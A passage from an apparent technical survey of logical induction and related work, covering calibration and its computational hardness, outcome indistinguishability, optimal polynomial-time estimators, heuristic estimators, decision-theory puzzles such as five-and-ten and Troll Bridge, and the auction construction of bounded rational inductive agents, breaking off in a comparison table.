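A short list of tests may be too easy to pass. Suppose the only requirement is that the average forecast match the frequency of rain. The method then forecasts 0 on the first day and, on each later day, predicts with complete certainty whatever happened the day before. The running total of outcomes minus forecasts never exceeds 1, so after T days the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain, which is excellent by this measure.

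Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster that must announce an upper limit on each day's rainfall and be right on 90% of days. The forecaster can do this without any rainfall data by announcing an enormous limit on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

A more demanding standard is *calibration*. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method achieves this on every sequence. In his example, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

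Dawid's example is the weather version of the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents," and continuity helps in the same way. If the weights of the tests vary continuously with the forecast, defensive forecasts in the example converge to 50%. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can then detect the failure.

Perdomo and Recht's version covers every test whose weight lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the forecast. There are infinitely many such tests, but a formula gives their combined effect, so the program only has to go through its past forecasts. After T forecasts, every test's running total is below 2√T, so after 10,000 forecasts the average error on each test is below 2%.

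Sharp cutoffs require some randomness. A forecaster who publishes only multiples of 5% can round 89% to 90% with probability 0.8 and to 85% with probability 0.2. The published forecasts are then approximately calibrated in the ordinary sense, provided the weather doesn't depend on how the rounding turns out. The error shrinks more slowly, at about 1/T^(1/3).

Calibration is still not enough for good forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, even if the clouds make tomorrow's weather obvious. Tests that take the clouds into account can detect this failure, but someone has to think to include those tests.

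### The difficulty with many outcomes

Takemura proved that the forecaster can also prevent any gain when there are more than two possible outcomes, as *Predictions as statements and decisions* explains. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, so the forecaster can no longer find a suitable one by halving an interval.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that this is a serious obstacle. If an algorithm could achieve even the continuous kind of calibration for d outcomes to precision ε, in total computing time polynomial in d and 1/ε, then a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD. The apparent hardness of this same class is also an obstacle to a fast MarketMaker.

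The proof uses the forecaster to solve a game between two players. In each round the forecaster announces probabilities for the players' next pair of moves. A simulation then draws each player's move from a smoothed best reply to the forecast for the other player. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the moves in rounds with a forecast near p occur with frequencies near p. Those frequencies also match the smoothed best replies to p, so each player is replying almost optimally to the other. The players are therefore in an approximate Nash equilibrium, and finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

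The result doesn't rule out fast calibration for a small, fixed number of outcomes. But the number is large in mathematics, where 20 sentences have about a million combinations of true and false.

A market could avoid the joint search by pricing sentences one at a time, if each order used only the price of its own sentence and the prices already set. It would then need only one round of halving per sentence. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" would have to use yesterday's price for one of them, so it would react to some gaps a day late. Pricing sentences this way wouldn't make LIA fast, because Budgeter would still have to go through all the combinations of truth values.

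Researchers have since looked for weaker kinds of calibration that remain useful with many outcomes. One candidate, decision calibration, considers only how forecasts affect people's decisions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can check for it in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) still lists how to define an efficient and meaningful notion of calibration for many outcomes as an open question.

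Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that even with yes-or-no outcomes, it is NP-hard in general to compute exactly how far a predictor is from being calibrated. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method for approximating this distance to any fixed accuracy.

### Predictions that pass for the real thing

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a good predictor entirely through a class of tests. The predictor gives each case, such as a cancer patient, a probability of some outcome, such as surviving for five years. A test receives a random case with either its real outcome or one simulated by tossing a coin weighted to the predicted probability, and outputs yes or no. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if, for every test in the class, the probability of a yes differs by at most ε between real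 and simulated outcomes.

Real outcomes don't have to be random. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups. Then predicting a one-half chance of survival for every patient passes. The same idea applies to the digits of π.

To build such a predictor, Dwork and colleagues start with any predictor and look for a test that can distinguish its simulated outcomes from real ones. If they find one, they use it to correct the predictions. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, and at most about 1/ε² corrections are needed. The size of the final predictor depends heavily on what the tests may use. In the table, s is the size of a test, q is the number of queries it may make to the predictor, d is the number of bits that describe a case, and c is some constant.

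| What the tests may use | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| The case and the outcome, with or without the prediction for that case | c × s/ε² |
| Also the predictions for up to q cases of the test's choosing | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Also the predictor's code | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

With ε = 0.1, q = 10 and, for simplicity, c = 1, the predictor is 100 times the size of a test in the first row and 10^100 times in the second. It is so much larger in the second because every correction adds a test that calls the previous predictor up to q times, so each new predictor contains q copies of the old one.

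A cleverer construction probably can't avoid this. Dwork and colleagues describe questions arranged in levels of increasing difficulty, where a quick test can check an answer at one level by using the predictor's answers at the level below. To pass all the tests, the predictor has to solve the hardest level, although no test does that much work. If a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as it appears, no fixed polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε can bound the predictor's running time.

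Traders in logical induction have a similar advantage, since their formulas can use the price of any sentence. A practical version might have to restrict which prices a trader can use, as well as how long it can compute.

### The best estimate that a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016; a later version adds Alexander Appel as an author) applies a related idea directly to mathematical questions. It begins with a bet on whether the license plate number 7614829 is prime. About 6% of numbers this size are prime, but this one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a bit under one in four. A friend's offer of 10 to 1 against its being prime is therefore a good bet to take, even though the number turns out not to be prime (it is 271 × 28,099).

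To say what makes such an estimate correct, Kosoy considers a whole class of questions, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. In other versions of the definition, ε shrinks more slowly or the programs may use random bits and *advice*, a short string that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself.

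Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions they are calibrated, the estimates for two incompatible claims sum to the estimate that one or the other is true, and conditional estimates follow the usual rule for conditional probabilities. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ by a vanishing amount on average. Logical induction has no comparable result, since two logical inductors can disagree for an arbitrarily long time.

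Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the problem:

- With advice of logarithmic length, one exists for every problem. The advice is simply the best short program for questions of that size, which may be impossible to compute.
- Without advice, one exists if a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. If the limit is log₂ K bits, there are only about 2K programs to try.
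- For some problems, none exists without advice. If all questions of size k have the same answer, one stored bit per size is enough to answer them all. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator would have to do as well as a program with that bit, so it would have to be essentially perfect, and for some problems no fast program is.

Cryptography provides an example of the second case. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and some hide a particular bit of their input so well that no fast program can guess it better than chance. Anyone can generate examples by choosing the input first and then computing the output. The optimal estimate for the hidden bit is always one half.

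These existence theorems don't provide a way to assign a probability to every sentence, a goal Kosoy deliberately avoids. Minimizing squared error requires answers to compare the estimates with. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime will be settled after a known amount of computing, but a bet that no odd perfect number exists might never be settled, and the usual axioms of set theory can't settle the continuum hypothesis.

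### Estimates from arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has explored estimates that improve with more arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π).

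Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once arguments have established all 20 digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum. G doesn't look for arguments itself, so it resembles a program that checks proofs more than one that finds them.

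Christiano and colleagues want the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates, and they want G to respect proofs, so that a proof that Y is at least 0 rules out a negative estimate. They also propose that G should be unable to predict its own errors. One version of this says that if Π′ is a part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, before G sees any argument, it should expect its later estimate to be 90. If it expected 95, it should already have moved its estimate to 95.

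This is hard to turn into a useful test, because G could recognize expressions that mention G and return whatever value satisfies the equation, without estimating anything better. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study *accuracy*, which requires G's errors to average out to zero over a known distribution of expressions, even when weighted by certain simple predictors. For one natural problem, the expected product of correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate estimate of a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions.

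In 2024, researchers had listed the properties they wanted the estimator G to have, but they had no algorithm for it. Since then, nobody seems to have proved that a general-purpose estimator can have all of those properties.

### What each method gives up

| | Tests | Error | Cost | Every sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIA | All polynomial-time traders | Vanishes, with no computable waiting time | Finite but enormous | Yes |
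| Defensive forecasting | A chosen family of continuous tests | At most M/√T after T forecasts | About d steps per forecast for d tests | No, only questions whose answers arrive |
| Outcome indistinguishability | A chosen class of yes-or-no tests | At most a chosen ε | From s/ε² to doubly exponential in 1/ε² | No, only random cases from a fixed distribution |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Comparison with all polynomial-time estimators | Within a vanishing margin of the best | Polynomial, sometimes with uncomputable advice | No, only classes of questions with definite answers |
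| Heuristic estimators | Consistency, respect for proofs, unpredictable errors | No general guarantee | Unknown, and #P-hard for one form of accuracy | Intended for any formal expression, but no general algorithm exists |

Defensive forecasting comes closest to a practical version of logical induction. Like logical induction, it has an opponent who bets, a continuity rule and a price at which the opponent can't gain, and it adds a rate that one can calculate in advance. It doesn't cover relations between sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. LIA covers them by valuing trades in every plausible world, which is one of the main reasons it is so slow.

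Even for a finite list of sentences, there is probably no fast way to enforce every Boolean relation. A price of $1 for a formula is coherent only if some combination of truth values makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is an NP-complete problem. A program could instead enforce only the relations its designer chose, such as that the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to $1 or that "φ and ψ" costs no more than φ. These are linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly even in large numbers. The program's prices could still violate any relation the designer left out, whereas a logical inductor's prices satisfy all of them in the limit.

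## Does adding a decision rule to a logical inductor give an ideal agent?

A logical inductor only sets prices. Adding a rule for choosing actions isn't enough to make it an ideal agent, as Garrabrant (2017) explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Under the obvious rule, the agent uses each day's prices to estimate how much it will get from each action if it takes that action, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

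### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and keeps whatever it takes. It should obviously take the 10. But suppose the market's prices that day include

- 2 cents for "the agent takes the 10";
- 0.02 cents for "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10".

The probability of getting $10, given that the agent takes the 10, is the second price divided by the first, or 1%. If the other 99% is assigned to getting nothing, the expected value of taking the 10 is 10 cents. The expected value of taking the 5 is correctly set at $5, so the agent takes the 5.

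A trader who knows that taking the 10 would get the agent $10 can buy 100 shares in "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10" for a total of 2 cents and sell one share in "the agent takes the 10" for 2 cents. If the agent took the 10, the trader would gain $99. But the agent takes the 5, so both sentences are false and the trader gains nothing. A trader who bets the other way keeps the estimate low, also loses nothing, and can place the same bet tomorrow.

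The logical induction criterion doesn't correct the mistake, because traders gain and lose only on what happens. If the agent never takes the 10, the criterion forces both prices toward zero, but the estimate depends on their ratio, which can stay at 1% forever.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to keep the estimate for the 10 near zero, so the agent converges to taking the 5. The forum post *Passing Troll Bridge* finds a gap in this argument. If the deductive process lists "if the agent takes the 10, it gets $10" before the agent chooses, a bet on that sentence can't lose in any plausible world. Budgeter then never shrinks the bet, so even a poor trader can bet enough to overwhelm the rich one. The post conjectures that any logical inductor could end up taking either amount, depending on the order in which proofs appear,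 in which case the criterion still doesn't guarantee the right choice.

### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual repair is to make the agent try every action from time to time. Garrabrant's version uses the agent's own prices. With a threshold of 1%, the agent follows these rules in order:

- If "the agent takes the 5" costs less than 1 cent, take the 5.
- If "the agent takes the 10" costs less than 1 cent, take the 10.
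- Otherwise, take the action with the higher estimate.

While the agent undervalues the 10, "the agent takes the 10" is true exactly when its own price is below 1 cent. As with the self-referential sentences discussed earlier, the price stays near that threshold, and the agent takes the 10 on about one day in a hundred. No efficient trader can predict which days. The trader holding down the estimate of the 10's value loses money on those days, until it can no longer keep the estimate low. The agent then learns to take the 10 on all but about 1% of days. Those exceptions cost it about 5 cents a day on average.

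The loss can be much larger than that. An agent that faces a thousand choices, each with one disastrous option, would choose the disastrous option about ten times. Some disasters are traps, from which the agent can never recover.

### When it matters what others expect

Exploration has another problem, even if every action is harmless. An action may have different consequences when taken as an experiment than when taken normally.

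Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose reward depends on what a predictor expects it to do. The agent again takes $5 or $10, but it also receives $100 times the market's probability that it will take the 5. Its total reward is:

| Market's probability that it takes the 5 | If it takes the 5 | If it takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $104 | $109 |
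| 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that almost always took the 5 would get about $104 a day. But the market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so the probability is the same whichever action the agent tries. Taking the 10 therefore always seems to earn an extra $5. The agent learns to take it, the market learns to predict this, and the agent gets about $11 a day.

In a 2021 conference paper, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a similar result for reinforcement learning agents that learn from rewards to estimate the value of each action. Such an agent can converge only to a policy whose actions are the best ones given that the agent follows that policy. Taking the 5 fails this test, since an agent known for taking the 5 would get $5 more by taking the 10.

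*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. But if the agent can foresee it too, its estimates for the other actions become unreliable again. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better for each player no matter what the other does, the other player can also exploit predictable cooperation. The post therefore suggests exploring whole policies, such as cooperating slightly more often than one expects the other player to, but acknowledges that ordinary agents built on logical inductors would defect against this policy too.

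### Knowing too much

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that an agent would have been better off not taking into account. Suppose a bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit, but a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent takes either $5 or $10, as before. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

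The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1. This earns $5 in the first case and $110 in the second, for an average of $57.50. But when the bit is 0, taking the $5 earns the agent $5 less than taking the $10 and brings it nothing in return. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 in both cases and averages only about $10.

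The same kind of problem comes up in poker. A player who bets only on good hands reveals them by betting, so the player does better with a policy of sometimes betting on bad ones. An agent that expects to learn the bit tomorrow would also want to replace its decision rule today, which suggests that the rule is not ideal.

An ordinary Bayesian agent could solve the problem by choosing the policy that looks best under its prior, the probabilities it had before learning anything. This approach, called updateless decision theory, is hard to combine with logical induction because a logical inductor's current prices don't come from updating a sensible prior, and its early prices may be absurd.

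Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent uses the market's prices from an earlier day to choose a policy, a program that takes today's prices and outputs an action. If the earlier prices left the bit uncertain, the agent can see that the $57.50 policy is best. A predictor with enough computing time to work out those prices can also foresee the policy, so the agent has a reason to choose one that gives good results when predicted.

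The agent must use an earlier day on which the market's prices are already sensible but don't yet reflect the facts that the agent should disregard. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no principled way to choose the day. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a later forum post, suggests replacing the early table of prices with an algorithm that the agent's future self can query.

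Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also address an agent's wish to replace its own decision rule. In *Understanding Trust*, they study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch basic results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Troll Bridge

In some problems the environment penalizes exploration itself. Demski describes one in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If it crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the version for learning agents, the reason is dumb if the agent is exploring or its axioms are inconsistent. It looks as if the agent could get the 10 by deciding to cross because crossing is a good idea.

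The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system of axioms can prove that "a proof of X would make X true", the theorem says that the system can prove X itself. Let X be "if the agent crosses today, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of X and the agent knows it. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, or its axioms must be inconsistent.
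3. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So a proof of X would make X true.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

Once the agent has found this proof, it crosses only when it explores, and on those days the bridge does blow up. It would give up the 10 points for crossing however small the loss from an explosion, even a millionth of a point, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

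According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the argument for this case. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches one and concludes that choosing a policy early doesn't help either, because the day on which the policy is chosen also gets later, and the market eventually finds the proof.

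One reader of *Troll Bridge* found the agent's reasoning sane, since an agent with grounds to think it would cross only by malfunctioning should stay off the bridge. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that only a madman would make it and that the rest of the game will therefore go badly. Otherwise, the player might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

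A simple reinforcement learner that explores but doesn't reason about proofs can cross the bridge if it starts out optimistic enough. It crosses on purpose every day and nothing bad happens. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring and never learns that the bridge is safe.

### A market that seems to cross

*Passing Troll Bridge* tries to fix the market instead of the decision rule. In its version of the problem, crossing safely is worth $1, staying is worth 50 cents and an explosion is worth nothing. A wealthy trader, the "enforcer", bets on a safe crossing whenever the estimate for crossing falls below 51 cents. It commits all its money before the estimate falls to 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money to do this, crossing looks better than staying. The agent crosses, the bridge almost always holds, and traders who bet against the enforcer tend to lose.

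In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing leads to an explosion would let another trader defeat the enforcer with an enormous riskless bet. The post therefore limits how many shares each trader can order based on its wealth. With this limit, a proof no longer guarantees that market prices will immediately reflect the proved statement, so step 1 of the argument above fails.

The post leaves one step unproved, namely that the enforcer is very unlikely to run out of money before the odds work in its favor. The modified market also isn't a logical inductor, because its beliefs about settled sentences catch up with their proofs too slowly, and a trader that increases its bets quickly can exploit the delay. Even so, according to the post, every theorem in the 2016 paper about the good properties of logical inductors still holds for the modified market. If so, two markets can share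 all these properties and still lead an agent to opposite decisions about crossing the bridge.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* blocks the same step of the argument in a different way. The agent's belief about what would happen if it crossed need not equal the conditional probability. It is a separate belief, subject only to a few consistency rules, and it could remain favorable even after the agent had proved that crossing leads to an explosion. This leaves open which rules such beliefs should obey.

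### Asymptotic decision theory

Another approach avoids exploration altogether. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about how its rewards arise. Each hypothesis is a function, called an embedder, that takes a whole agent as input and returns a reward. The agent applies two tests:

- It plugs itself into each embedder and uses a logical inductor to check whether the result matches the reward it really gets. It drops the embedders that don't match.
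- Among the rest, it picks the embedder that promises the highest attainable reward, and acts as that embedder recommends.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose one embedder correctly describes the rewards and another wrongly assigns no reward to taking the $10. While the agent takes the $5, both correctly predict the $5 reward. But the correct embedder also predicts $10 for taking the $10, so the agent tries it. An embedder that wrongly predicts a higher reward for switching soon fails the first test.

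The design also does well when a predictor has less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor pays $1 million to agents it expects to decline a further $1,000. The predictor can't foresee an exploring agent's rare experiments, so the agent learns to take the $1,000 and loses the million. Asymptotic decision theory can evaluate the strategy "always decline the $1,000" and find that it earns the million.

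Its optimism is safe only because the list is finite. With an infinite list, the agent could keep pressing a button forever even though every press gives an electric shock. If the nth embedder predicts n shocks followed by endless rewards, then after any number of shocks some embedder still predicts that the next press will bring a reward. The design also treats each choice separately, so it is unsuitable for plans with several steps, and it fails on a problem similar to Garrabrant's example with the bit.

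The original paper on asymptotic decision theory included a theorem that the agent does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on a given list. The later write-up rejects the theorem and gives counterexamples. In one, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent not to take. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at $10. The agent always finds the other box more attractive in hindsight, and it takes the shiny box on about 50.5% of days. A fixed strategy of always taking the same box would earn an average of $505 a day against this predictor, while the agent gets about $5. This example may not refute the theorem as first stated, because the original theorem concerned a limiting version of the agent, which a program in the environment may be unable to compute.

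The write-up proposes a narrower class of fair problems and conjectures that the agent performs well on them. It reports one failed attempt to prove the conjecture and two failed attempts to disprove it, and says the conjecture is probably false.

### Two inductors in a repeated game

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, announced in MIRI's *June 2018 Newsletter* (2018), gives a more positive result about agents built on logical inductors that play against each other. The players face the same game every day. Each uses a logical inductor to predict the others and takes the action it estimates to be best, except when it explores, which it does less and less often.

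A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of joint moves in which no player who knows only their own part would gain by changing it. Traffic lights are an example. A driver who sees green expects the others to stop, so going is best, and a driver who sees red expects the others to go, so stopping is best.

The proof adapts a 1997 argument about calibrated forecasters. Logical inductors are calibrated, so across all the days when a player makes nearly the same predictions, the other players' moves occur about as often as predicted. The player takes an action only when it is the best reply to that day's predictions. If an action is the best reply to several predictions, it is also the best reply to any average of them, just as someone who should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% and when it is 80% should also carry one at 70%. So each action is the best reply to the others' average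 play on the days when the player took it. Any long-run frequencies that the moves approach therefore form a correlated equilibrium.

The "kinda" in the title refers to the assumption that, in the limit, no player believes their own move is evidence about anyone else's. Suppose a player gets $1 if two coins show different sides, 1 cent if both show heads and nothing if both show tails. The opponent wants the coins to match and can predict every move except the exploratory ones. The player settles on heads and earns 1 cent a day, whereas at equilibrium they would mix heads and tails and earn about 50 cents.

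Exploring tails wins $1, which makes tails look attractive, but the opponent matches tails whenever the player chooses it deliberately. The two choices balance when about 1% of the player's tails are exploratory, because tails then also earns 1 cent on average. Yet the opponent shows heads nearly every day, so the best reply would be tails. The post predicts that the assumption will hold when the players have similar computing power, but doesn't prove this even for identical players.

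Correlated equilibrium is also a modest standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect. The post describes how a convention could arise by accident in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver's market starts with a rich trader who makes swerving look bad on even days, and the other driver's market has a similar trader for odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the other's days, and the habit probably continues after both traders have lost their money, because going straight on the wrong day causes a crash.

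Agents that can inspect each other's code have more options, such as cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but Levine says nearly all of that design space is unexplored.

### Why better beliefs are not enough

Some of these failures don't come from logical induction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same decision rule with Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. They choose the action with the best expected result given that they take it. One reason the paper gives for using this rule instead of one based on causal effects is that it allows new ways to cooperate. A Bayesian prior supplies an estimate for an action the agent never takes, but experience can't correct that estimate, just as it can't correct a market's.

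The logical induction criterion constrains prices, so an agent can meet it while taking the $5 every day. Exploration makes the agent collect evidence about each action, but the criterion doesn't require exploration, and in Newcomb's problem the evidence is of the wrong kind. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes learning both from what earlier agents did and from what traders predicted, which the criterion doesn't require either.

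A standard has to apply to the choice itself to rule out the agent that always takes the $5. For example, it could forbid an agent to keep ignoring a promise of $10 without ever testing it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* gives such a criterion, which judges an agent by its choices and the rewards they bring.

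## Can a criterion be stated for choices as well as beliefs?

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer apply the strategy of logical induction to decisions. They state two conditions on an agent's choices and expectations, and call an agent that meets both a *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. They prove that a program can meet both conditions, and derive other good properties from the conditions alone.

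### Choices, estimates and promises

In each round the agent faces a *decision problem*, a finite list of options. It picks one, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next problem may be quite different, and it may depend on the agent's earlier choices.

The theory doesn't define rewards for the options an agent doesn't take. Most theories of repeated choice assume that every option has a definite reward whether or not the agent takes it, and this causes problems when the environment predicts the agent. In one of the paper's examples, the first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks the first option, and otherwise gives 0. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to take and would then prefer the other one, so no agent can both know every logical fact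 and always choose the best option. A BRIA only has to learn from the rewards it receives, and it receives 0 every time it takes the second option.

A *hypothesis* is a rule that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward. A hypothesis about chess might recommend a knight move and promise a 60% chance of winning. The agent has to consider a fixed set of hypotheses, typically all those that some program can compute within a time limit, such as a constant times t² steps in round t. The paper calls these hypotheses efficiently computable. The 2016 paper used the term for any polynomial time limit, but the results also hold in that case.

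### The two conditions

Write aₜ for the agent's estimate in round t, hₜ for a hypothesis's promise and rₜ for the reward. The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. The average

[(a₁ − r₁) + (a₂ − r₂) + … + (a_T − r_T)] / T

must eventually stay below any positive margin, however small.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in round t if hₜ > aₜ. It *tests* a hypothesis by taking the recommended option and counting the round as a test. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over all its tests so far, so it is negative if the rewards have fallen short of the promises. The agent *covers* the hypothesis if one of two things is true:

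- the agent rejects it in only finitely many rounds;
- in the rounds when the agent rejects it, its record falls toward minus infinity.

A BRIA must cover every hypothesis in the set.

An agent can easily meet either condition alone without choosing well. If it always estimates 0, it never overestimates, and if it always estimates 1, it never rejects anything. To meet both conditions, an agent must raise its estimate to match any promise that holds up in tests, and then earn that much on average.

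A simpler rule would drop the promises and have the agent test various policies, then follow whichever earned the most. The paper shows how this can fail if the agent tests the policies on different problems. Suppose the agent is offered numbers and receives the number it picks. One policy takes the largest number. The other takes the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only on the pair 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only on the pair 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 per test and the second earns 0.6. The second policy therefore looks better, although it never earns more than the first on the same problem and sometimes earns less.

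Promises correct this bias because a hypothesis that recommends the largest number can promise 0.4 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. It keeps its promise on any test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. Testing policies at random would also remove the bias, but only if the agent had a source of randomness that the environment couldn't predict.

### An auction for control

The paper's agent runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. After every round, each hypothesis in the auction also gets a small allowance.

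Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that no amount of bad luck shuts it out forever. But the total the agent hands out to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must shrink to zero. For example, the agent can give hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) dollars in each round n after round i.

Suppose the agent chooses every round between a left box that pays 60 cents and a right box that pays 20 cents. A reliable hypothesis recommends the left box and promises 60 cents. An overpromising one recommends the right box and promises 90 cents. Each starts with $1 and, to keep the numbers simple, gets an allowance of 1/n dollars after round n.

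| Round | Overpromising hypothesis: wealth | Its bid | Reliable hypothesis: wealth | Its bid | Box taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $1.00 | $0.60 | Right |
| 2 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $2.00 | $0.60 | Right |
| 3 | $1.10 | $0.90 | $2.50 | $0.60 | Right |
| 4 | $0.73 | $0.73 | $2.83 | $0.60 | Right |
| 5 | $0.45 | $0.45 | $3.08 | $0.60 | Left |
| 6 | $0.65 | $0.65 | $3.28 | $0.60 | Right |
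| 7 | $0.37 | $0.37 | $3.45 | $0.60 | Left |
| 8 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $3.59 | $0.60 | Left |
| 9 | $0.63 | $0.63 | $3.72 | $0.60 | Right |

The overpromising hypothesis wins the first four rounds and loses most of its money doing so. It then has to accumulate enough allowance to win again, and the allowance keeps shrinking. It next wins in rounds 14, 21 and 32. Each win costs it at least 40 cents, and its starting dollar and allowances total only about $15.39 by round one million, so it wins fewer than 40 of those rounds. The reliable hypothesis breaks even whenever it wins, and its money grows only from its allowance.

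The agent's estimate is never below 60 cents, so the agent never rejects the reliable hypothesis. It rejects the overpromising one in most rounds, which is justified because the record falls by 70 cents with every test.

### Why the auction meets the conditions

No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so none can go into debt. If the hypotheses start with nothing, their total losses on bids therefore can't exceed the total allowance. The winning bids are the agent's estimates, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance either. This bound divided by the number of rounds shrinks to zero, which gives the first condition.

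For the second condition, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis in infinitely many rounds. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis must have had too little money to bid its full promise, and so less than $1, because otherwise the winning bid would have been at least as high as the promise. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have won repeatedly and lost nearly all of that money. Its record in those rounds is therefore below $1 minus its total allowance, a bound that falls without limit.

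### What the auction costs to run

The existence theorem requires a set of hypotheses that a program can list. If computing any one of them takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q is any quickly computable function that grows without limit, however slowly. If the hypotheses run in quadratic time, for example, the agent could take about t² × log log t steps. With logarithms to base 2, the extra factor is only about 4 in round one million.

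This takes far less computation than LIA, but the factor q(t) has to be large enough for the number of hypotheses in the auction, so a designer who keeps the overhead low has to wait longer to test many hypotheses. If only log log t of them take part, the tenth doesn't join until round 2^1,024. With the allowance schedule above, almost t hypotheses take part in round t, so the agent runs nearly a million of them in round one million.

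The agent must be slower than its hypotheses. If it could compute its choices within their time limit, some hypothesis could run the same computation, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because testing it means taking the recommended option. So it would repeatedly reject the hypothesis without any evidence against it. The proof assumes that the agent faces at least two options and estimates its reward at less than 1 in infinitely many rounds.

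### What replaces the trader, the price and the fixed point

| | LIA | The auction |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Traders that buy and sell shares | Hypotheses that recommend an option and promise a reward |
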